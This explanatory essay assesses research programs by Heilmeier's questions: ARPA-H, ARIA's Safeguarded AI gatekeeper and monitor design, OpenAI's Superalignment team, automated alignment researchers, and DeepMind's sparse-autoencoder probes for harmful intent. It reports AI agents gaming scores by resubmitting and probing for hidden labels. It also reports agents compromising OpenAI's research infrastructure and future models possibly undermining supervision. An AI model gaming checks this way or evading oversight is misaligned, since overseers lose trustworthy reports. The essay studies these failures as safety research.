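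Agencies can sometimes cover a new subject without adding a question to the list. Matheny thought the list lacked a question about whether the work would get done anyway, similar to the one ARPA-E asks its applicants. ARPA-H covers this in its guidance to question 3, which tells candidates to explain why the work would still not be done in five years without the agency. However, guidance is easy to delete without anyone noticing, as ARPA-H did with its warning about dual use.

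A separate question also achieves little if nobody checks the answer. The 2023 guide required measurable criteria for the exams but not for access or misuse, so a manager could promise an affordable treatment, pass every exam, and deliver something that few patients could pay for. The guide's sample metrics included "patient access doubles", which remains in the 2026 version. A manager who puts that metric in the final exam will have to meet it whether or not the guide has a ninth question.

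## ARIA and its Safeguarded AI programme

On April 14, 2021, DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, gave evidence to the parliamentary committee on the bill that would create the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2021), a minister asked him how DARPA decides when to start and stop its projects. Highnam said that a project begins with the Heilmeier questions, and that there were five of them, not eight. He said the questions "look easy, but they are very hard to answer well", and called answering them the creative act in the DARPA model.

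He said less about stopping projects. DARPA's projects have metrics, independent evaluations and an end. The agency could also have grounds to stop a project if it was overtaken by events, but he said this was very rare. At ARIA, the largest planned award in the Safeguarded AI programme was overtaken by events before anyone had received it.

### What ARIA asks

ARIA does not seem to have adopted Heilmeier's list itself. ARIA's *Programme Call* (2024), a guide for applicants, does not mention Heilmeier, though it covers most of the same subjects as his questions. Applicants must explain their idea and give a strong reason to expect it to work. They must list the technical risks, say how the approach differs from what others are funding or developing, and supply metrics, milestones, a dated plan and a budget. ARIA also asks about legal and ethical risks and why the team wants to do the work.

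The guide weakens some of the eight questions. It has no instruction to avoid jargon, and its version of "Who cares?" is mostly about how applicants would commercialize the result. Applicants propose milestones but no midterm or final exam, so they never have to say which result would show that the project had failed.

For a whole program, ARIA looks for a capability that would change people's view of what is possible, could bring massive social and economic returns, and is unlikely to appear without ARIA. The program must also fall within an "opportunity space", a broad field chosen by a programme director. ARIA's *How we're working* says such a field should be "important if true", which is close to Heilmeier's question about success beyond your wildest dreams. None of these criteria covers Heilmeier's questions about cost, duration or exams.

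Former DARPA staff brought some of its habits to ARIA. Joshua Elliott and JP Chretien, both former DARPA managers, supported ARIA's programme directors and now teach program design in a course called BiTS. Kathleen Fisher, who once led a DARPA program on secure software, became ARIA's chief executive in 2026.

The central document of an ARIA program is its "programme thesis". Unlike a DARPA manager, who makes the case for a program inside the agency, an ARIA director publishes the case, invites criticism, and lists what is still unresolved. Public comments on the first Safeguarded AI thesis, from February 2024, persuaded ARIA to bring in, much earlier than planned, teams from industries that might use the technology. Anyone can also compare versions of the thesis to see what the agency has changed its mind about. But because the director expects to revise the thesis, it is a poor place to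 set the fixed "exams" that Heilmeier wanted for checking a program's success.

### How the gatekeeper works

The program's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as davidad. He wanted to get useful work out of an AI system that nobody can trust. He later compared such a system to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a properly engineered vessel.

The thesis *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes current practice as two kinds of test. In an evaluation, testers put a set of questions to a model and estimate how often it gives an unsafe answer. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke its worst behavior. Both can show that a model is dangerous, but neither provides much evidence about situations that nobody tried. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 random trials without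 a failure, and even then the result holds only for situations like those in the sample.

Dalrymple wanted a mathematical proof that would cover every situation in a defined and possibly infinite range. He called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". Suppose that an electricity company wants an AI system to run a large battery (an invented example):

1. Engineers, with AI assistants, write a world model. This is a mathematical description of everything relevant to the task, such as how demand varies, how the battery heats up and what happens when a power line fails. People review every change to it, as programmers review changes to software.
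2. They write a specification, which defines harm in terms of the world model and sets a limit on its probability.
3. A powerful AI system, locked in a secure facility, produces a controller for the battery, together with a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small program checks the proof. Its own correctness has been proved separately. If the proof fails, nobody installs the controller. If it passes, representatives of the people affected still decide whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.
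5. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the world model. In one version of the design, the monitor also checks before each action that a simpler backup controller could still bring the battery back to a safe state afterwards. If it could not, the backup takes over.

The design could work because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, the AI system might give every possible state of the battery a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and, under the world model, does not rise on average from one moment to the next. If the battery starts with a score of 0.0001, its chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.0001, because a higher chance would push the average score above 0.0001. The checker only has to confirm that the score meets these three conditions, regardless of how the AI system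 found it or whether the system was trying to deceive anyone.

Mathematicians call a score of this kind a supermartingale, and one of the 22 theory projects listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is about using them as certificates. The theory teams' main task was to define a single language for world models, specifications and proofs. It had to cover both smooth physical change and sudden switching, and both known probabilities and cases where nobody knows the odds. (The thesis describes this language in terms such as "σ-compact" and "monad", so it would need a rewrite to satisfy Heilmeier's first question.)

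### Importance, risk, cost and time

The more modest of Dalrymple's two answers to "Who cares?" was that industries such as power, medicine and telecommunications could use AI where it is now too unreliable. He wanted a demonstration by the end of the program in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

His ambitious answer concerned human extinction. It might be in the interest of governments and companies to agree to follow a safe route to superhuman AI if they could see one that took less than 15 years and earned more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI could earn along the way. They would then use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers, partly to defend humanity against rogue AI. This outcome depended on decisions by governments and companies that laboratory results could not determine.

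In the thesis, Dalrymple acknowledged that a method that makes AI systems reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. He expected the machine learning part of the program to "substantially facilitate AI misuse" if it succeeded, so he wanted that part done in secret. The theory and tools would be developed in public, and the applications teams could keep their work proprietary. He was also unsure whether Britain could attract a strong enough team. His list of open questions did not include whether AI companies would move too fast for the plan.

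ARIA gave the program £59 million. The first call, for theory, was worth £3.5 million, according to ARIA (2024). Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) advertised another £14.2 million for software and user interfaces. The largest award, £18 million, was for one organization to do all the machine learning. The program began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA cared a great deal about what kind of organization would receive the £18 million award. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its June call for applications, ruled out for-profit companies and any university that wanted to host the work directly. Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. They could write up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on governance, security and finance.

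### The tests and what they leave out

Dalrymple built each part of the program around an objection a skeptic might raise, and chose a demonstration that would refute it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for teams to plan the machine learning work, added dates.

| Part of the program | The skeptic's claim | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools | Nobody can formally define safety in the real world | A complete definition of the language, then working software | September 2026, then August or September 2027 |
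| Machine learning | AI systems that provably meet such a definition would not be competitive | A controller that performs better and withstands trouble better than uncertified ones, in simulation | End of 2027 |
| Applications | Nobody would use them | A choice of two to four fields, then finished products or real pilots | July 2026, then end of 2027 |

ARIA initially planned to judge the theory teams largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. The first measure is a reasonable proxy for whether 22 groups of mathematicians are working on the same thing, but they could build on each other's theorems for years without producing a language that an engineer could use. The deadline for a complete definition is a better test, because programmers then have to turn the definition into software and will find out what is missing.

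The machine learning test had a more serious gap, because doing well in simulation shows only that a controller can handle the simulator. If the simulator and the world model contained the same mistake, for example about how fast a battery overheats, the proof and the test could both give good results that were wrong.

A pilot in a working power system would expose that kind of mistake, so the applications test was the strongest of the three. But the pilot would provide little evidence about rare disasters. If the true chance of harm were 1 in 1,000 each day, a six-month pilot would pass without incident about 84 percent of the time.

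ARIA also chose fields where a world model would be relatively easy to get right. In its thesis, it asked for problems that science already understands, that people can measure, and that stay predictable despite small disturbances. This choice is sensible for a first demonstration, but success would be weak evidence about fields that do not meet those conditions.

According to the University of Oxford (2025), nine teams were working on applications by spring 2025, including one on AI that manages business processes. Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its models. Such interviews are slow, but they are one of the few ways to find out what a world model has left out.

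### Whether the model and the specification are right

The main objection to Safeguarded AI is that a proof only moves the uncertainty to the world model it relies on. Nathan Labenz raised this with Dalrymple in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz said he had never understood how anyone could become confident enough in a world model to let an AI system do whatever the model allowed.

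Dalrymple replied that the best scientific theories are simple, and have been for hundreds of years. Physicists have tested their theories at scales far beyond anything that matters to a power station. Engineering designs and the proofs about them can be too complicated for people to follow, but the proofs would rest on scientific assumptions that people can read. He imagined thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists checking those assumptions with the help of AI. He also said that people misunderstand what the model is for. It has to support claims such as a less than 1 percent chance of three hurricanes at once, rather than predict the weather in 15 years.

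This is a good answer for the laws of physics, but it is less convincing for a particular power grid, which also has aging equipment, wrong records and people who ignore instructions. A model can get the science right and still contain wrong facts about the grid. The 2024 thesis itself lists keeping grid models up to date, for example as people install rooftop solar panels, as a problem that the technology might help to solve.

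Small errors can matter too. In the battery example, the proof requires that the danger score does not rise on average. Suppose the real battery ages a little faster than the model assumes, and the score rises by one millionth at each step. After 10,000 steps, the limit on the chance of disaster rises from 0.0001 to 0.0001 + 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.0101, about a hundred times higher. The monitor might well miss such a slow drift.

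The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. Dalrymple's example requires the AI system to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This formula counts the futures in which at least one person is harmed, so one injury weighs as much as a blackout that kills thousands. It also leaves unclear what "doing nothing" means for a grid controller, which might shut down or hand over to a human operator. And if the limit applies to each day separately, the chance of harm over a year could reach 3.6 percent. Dalrymple meant the formula only as an illustration, and careful authors could fix all three problems, but the checker would not detect them.

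*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter in SoTA Letters by Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so requiring any compression takes a longer specification. Ammann concedes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for real systems remains hard.

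Labenz also doubted that many small guarantees would add up to a safe world. Dalrymple replied that he would verify narrow things that protect people broadly, such as an automated factory that can make protective masks and nothing else. To stop an AI system from hiding anything in a design, he would add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, until a single answer was best and the system could prove it. He estimated that tasks with unique answers make up 5 to 12 percent of the economy. That is a large amount of work, but it leaves out most of what people want from AI, and anyone willing to take the risk could do the rest without a gatekeeper.

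Others thought the plan would take too long. Dalrymple estimated in 2022 that an earlier version would need 5 to 10 years, and recalled that the AI researcher Connor Leahy had said 30 to 60 and called it hopeless. In 2026 Dalrymple still believed the method could work, and said the theory was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027. But he said it would have had to be ready already to prevent the release of dangerous superintelligence.

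### Canceled before the first deadline

Applications for the £18 million award were due on October 1, 2025. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled that the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that he could stop it. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed at once.

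ARIA canceled the machine learning work before any of the deadlines in the April call, so no exam prompted the decision. The earliest deadline was in May 2026, when the new organization was supposed to approve the software requirements. Dalrymple relied on his own surprise at four or five models in a row, and on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete.

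METR's measurements were a good reason to worry, but they covered software tasks, and ARIA needed systems that could also model power grids and prove things about them. ARIA had asked a better question when it required every applicant to propose a metric for each technical objective, measure how well existing tools did on it, and predict how much those results would improve over two years, both from the applicant's own work and from general progress in AI. The answers would have shown where ARIA's money could still make a difference, but Dalrymple did not mention the answers when he explained the decision.

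Later evidence mostly supports him on the proofs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks in which ordinary language models had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded in 82 percent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. ARIA says much less about world models, where the worst uncertainties lie.

The cancellation probably saved ARIA from paying for tools that AI companies were about to build anyway, as happened with Elliott's language program at DARPA. But the canceled organization was supposed to maintain the program's software after 2027. ARIA moved the £18 million to the theory and tools, and is still working out who will maintain them.

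*Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's current web page for the program, explains that ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of releasing AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA then decided that rapid progress was "falsifying the hypothesis" that the public might not get open access to AI with dangerous uses. None of the program's tests concerned that hypothesis, although "falsifying" suggests an experimental result. ARIA allowed the nine applications teams to finish their projects and said a few might get extensions, but it dropped the planned second round and moved its main effort to cybersecurity.

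In spring 2026 Dalrymple became the program's technical adviser and handed its leadership to Ammann, who had worked on it from the start. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* presents the change as a normal handover, saying that Dalrymple had led the program for almost three years, the usual length of a director's appointment. He had also become much more optimistic that AI systems would turn out to be good, and had begun to work on that instead.

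In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gave two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, and an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple thought China's effort to make its own advanced chips without ASML, the Dutch company that controls a key step in producing them, had ended any chance that the major powers would agree to slow down.

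The program now aims to make society more resilient by letting AI agents produce software and other designs with proofs that they are correct. The answer to "Who cares?" has therefore changed from everyone a rogue AI might kill to everyone who depends on vulnerable software. The second group is easier to help by the end of 2027. Ammann defines success within the program's lifetime as credible demonstrations on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. Her thesis sets no numerical target for either.

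### A red team every eight weeks

DARPA, which balked at the cost of formal reasoning in 1975, later funded the best evidence that the new plan can work. Its HACMS program, which Fisher led, produced provably correct software for vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. But verification takes a lot of labor. One team needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

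ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, offered £20 million to find out whether AI could make such proofs practical for important software. ARIA has since chosen eight projects and raised the total to £22 million. The projects include work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. Each team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it meets a stated specification. An independent red team, which has watched the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break the software. In the last week, the builders study the results and agree on a new target with ARIA. One of ARIA's example targets is the part of a server that handles remote logins. The builders would have to prove that it stays secure whatever an outsider sends it, and the red team would look for an attack that the proof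 did not cover.

This exam tests the assumptions as well as the result, which makes it better than the original ones in an important way. ARIA told applicants that a specification may be incomplete, that real attackers may do things nobody listed, and that the proof may rest on parts of the system that fail in use. A successful attack would reveal at least one such mistake within weeks. The world model is also easier to write for a computer program than for a power grid, because a program is already precisely defined.

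But red-teamers cannot try everything, which is the weakness Dalrymple described in 2024. A week without a successful attack is little evidence against a flaw that might take a year to find. The proof does narrow the search, because attackers can concentrate on its assumptions.

The exam also excludes attacks that rely on badly configured systems, compromised suppliers, physical signals that leak from a machine, or tricking people. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide.

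Changing the targets every eight weeks lets the program keep up with AI, which the original plan could not do. It also lets a team that has struggled with one target propose an easier one, if ARIA agrees. ARIA has scheduled an interim milestone after three cycles, around February 2027 for teams that started on time. It will judge teams on nine criteria, none of them numerical, including the completeness of the specification, how well the software stands up to the red team, and whether anyone is likely to use it.

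## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its four-year deadline

Dalrymple assumed that nobody could trust a very capable AI system, so he wanted to contain it and check its work. A year before his program began, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had set out to make such systems themselves trustworthy, with a deadline of July 2027. It created the Superalignment team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, but disbanded the team after about ten months.

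### The announcement as a proposal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) answers most of Heilmeier's questions, although it was partly a recruitment notice and nobody had asked the company to answer them.

OpenAI aimed to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. OpenAI did not list the core challenges, so an outsider could not have checked whether they had all been solved. It explained more clearly that current practice, training on people's ratings, stops working once people can't judge the answers. As for Heilmeier's question "Who cares?", OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction.

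The team's new idea was to automate much of the research. It would build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it on vast computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. This automated researcher had to be aligned first. The team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate difficult work, and to automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside a model. It would then deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. OpenAI could easily have made this last step an exam by counting how many planted faults the team found, but it set no date or pass mark.

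OpenAI gave only thin reasons to expect success, mainly that early experiments had shown promise and that its metrics were improving. It admitted that it might fail, and warned in a footnote that future models might detect and undermine supervision.

OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. This was a total, as Heilmeier wanted, but in computing power rather than money.

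The largest gap in OpenAI's plan is the lack of clear exams. It set no midterm, and the closest it came to a final exam was in another footnote, where it wrote that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that persuaded "the machine learning and safety community". OpenAI did not say who belonged to this community, how many of them had to agree, or what evidence they should ask for. A numerical target might have been worse, since nobody knew what to measure, but expert agreement is also only a proxy for success, because experts can accept a mistaken argument.

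### A small model teaches a large one

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise superhuman AI, so the team's best-known work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), tried to measure a substitute, in which a small model supervised a larger one. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels and, for comparison, trained a copy of it on the correct labels.

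Their score, performance gap recovered, is

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on true labels − weak supervisor).

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of answers right, and the large one gets 90 percent after training on true labels. If the large model gets 81 percent after training on the small model's labels instead, the score is (81 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.7. EleutherAI, a research group that also studied the method, pointed out that a large model that copied every answer of the small one, including the mistakes, would score 0. The score is unreliable when the small model is nearly as accurate as the large model trained on true labels. If they got 60 and 64 percent, an error of one percentage point in measuring the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels would change the score by 0.25.

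A large student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal before this training starts. The teacher's labels mostly show it which task to do. With enough training on those labels, though, it also starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. These were the main results:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | With the best added method |
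|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | about half, with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the models were closer | higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10% | 10 to 20 points more |

The method that worked best on language questions rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. In chess, the researchers put models of intermediate size between teacher and student, and each one trained the next. This chain of models was a small trial of OpenAI's plan to align AI step by step. The chain helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on chatbot replies.

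The weak result on chatbot replies mattered most, because developers use such predictions to train their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman AI without further work. They had held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, which makes the results more trustworthy. But nobody had said beforehand what score would count as success.

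The researchers also gave two reasons the test might be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may learn to imitate a human supervisor's mistakes, but the large models in the experiment had not practiced imitating small ones. The large models had also read text by people who could do many of the tasks, and a superhuman skill would not appear in human writing in the same way. The researchers suggested checking the analogy by having third graders supervise the strongest models.

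As an exam, the score has the same limit as the invented honesty test. Calculating it requires the true labels, which nobody has for the superhuman tasks that worried OpenAI. Burns and colleagues did not claim to know fully what would count as a solution. They expected to need a thorough understanding of when and why a method works, because good benchmark results alone would not justify enough trust in it.

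### Twenty percent of what?

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) drew on half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said the team never got close to the promised 20 percent, and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest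 hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how OpenAI would count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, the New Yorker's figure would not yet mean that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI might also have counted other teams' work, because it had pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute. With so many possible meanings, the team could not hold OpenAI to the pledge.

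Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its broader research arm. That could have brought safety research closer to the models it was for, but it left no team dedicated to the four-year goal.

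None of these accounts mentions a test result, and the team ended more than a year before its halfway point, the natural time for a midterm exam. An exam might have helped Leike, who could have argued that the team needed a certain amount of computing power to reach an agreed score. But it would not have guaranteed him anything, since DARPA stopped paying for speech research after Harpy passed, and Leike's dispute was also about what the company valued.

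### An intern by September 2026

OpenAI has since set dates for automating research in general. In October 2025, Altman said he expected AI to assist with research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and to work as a more capable researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

The company met the first target by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Agents were succeeding at harder tasks than in January, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to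 eight hours. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

This was a better exam than the 2023 footnote because it had a date and a description that an outsider could understand. But OpenAI set the target, published no pass mark, and judged the result itself. The bigger difference from 2023 is that the Superalignment team was supposed to show that its automated researcher was aligned before relying on it, while an intern can meet OpenAI's definition by being useful. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that is aligned and fully able to improve itself.

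OpenAI planned to use an automated researcher to solve alignment by July 2027, but it now expects to have one eight months after that deadline.

### Agents work on the 2023 score

Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival company, where he and others tested a version of the original plan using the original score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents a small model, a larger one and a set of chatbot replies to compare. Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five more days, with 800 hours of combined working time and at a cost of about $18,000.

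The task resembles the one on which OpenAI had recovered about 10 percent, but the models and data were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The 97 percent figure is also too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and had in effect used the test for practice.

Tests on new tasks are more informative. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in math and 47 percent in code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Another method recovered 75 percent in math but worsened results on code. It relied on the large model's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

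Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this with the large model's own prediction, and trains on the corrected labels. It had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the small experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers had tried only a simple way of getting predictions from the model, so a better version may work.

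Some agents found ways around the problem. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. In a math task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. In a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not predicted any of the tricks. Anthropic said it had chosen a problem unusually suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no such clear score.

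### Ten failures with existing tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from this analogy to faults that developers already measure. They chose ten, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip.

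The agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, a method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The 2023 score was similar, but the top of its scale was the model's result with true labels. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

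The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each problem, so the highest score will overstate how good that method is. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors of around 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points too high. The researchers therefore kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the highest visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always to Petri, an automated audit in which an AI system draws the model into difficult conversations. When agents practiced on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

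Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because people had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues take the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining what the agents find.

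The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as a winner.

The most ambitious trial used one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, to train an early version of a slightly more capable one, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 percent on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is impressive for a method that used only about 2,400 training examples, and close to what OpenAI had in mind in 2023. But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, whereas in the experiments on small models Petri was a test it had not been optimizing for. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive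 further training on other tasks.

### Research that only looks right

All this work depends on tests that somebody already trusts. Agents have no such test when a failure is unknown, or when they must judge whether a safety proposal is good. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe three of their own runs. In the most successful run, the agents reached the top score almost immediately, then invented harder tests and worked on those. When the team asked for a blog post and had an AI model grade it, the agents mostly resubmitted nearly the same text in case it got a higher grade by chance.

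*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could fail even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. If agents make systematic mistakes in these tasks, and neither people nor other agents notice, the research may look convincing and still be wrong. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing they had aligned it. An obvious failure would be better, because developers would at least know they had no solution.

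OpenAI's 2023 footnote offers little protection against this, because mistaken research of this kind could also convince the machine learning and safety community. The risk grows if automated researchers also write the evidence that the community has to judge. As with ARPA-H's supervisory agent, examiners could plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers find, but they could plant only the kinds of mistake that somebody had thought of.

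## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a test that led to a change of course

Reviewers who see only a model's answers can be fooled by work that looks right but isn't. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the model, so that people have something else to check. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular method, had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task the team itself had chosen. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

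### A few active features

A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers called activations. Early researchers hoped that each position in the list, or neuron, would stand for one concept. A few do, but most respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A model can hold more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap.

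A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a list of features *z*, usually much longer than *x* and nearly all zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed pattern for each active feature, multiplied by the feature's strength. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a common form of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

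‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations *x* and the rebuilt ones *x̂*. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths, weighted by λ. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* strongest features.

Researchers don't specify which features the network should find. Afterwards, they look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for, or use a language model to do this. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

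Both terms of the loss are proxies for understanding, and they can mislead. Suppose a model represents French text as (1, 0) and questions as (0, 1), so that a French question gives the activations (3, 3). An autoencoder can reconstruct these with two features of strength 3, for a penalty of 6λ, or with one diagonal "French question" feature of strength about 4.2, for a penalty of about 4.2λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single feature has the lower loss, even though the model represents French and questions separately.

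Researchers could catch such errors if they knew the true features, but they know them only in synthetic data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind with 128 true features. An autoencoder that kept 20 features at a time recovered 98.4 percent of the true features, while one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4 percent, although keeping more features normally makes reconstruction easier.

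### Detecting harmful intent

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured its progress by how far it could reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested the method on a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible.

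The task was to recognize when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request is disguised. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labeled examples, adds up the results, and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough. The researchers compared it with probes that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They did not expect these probes to beat the baseline on familiar kinds of prompt, but they thought a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar ones, because such a probe would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

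The researchers took activations from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing, to some harmful requests and made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used other tricks, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

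The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
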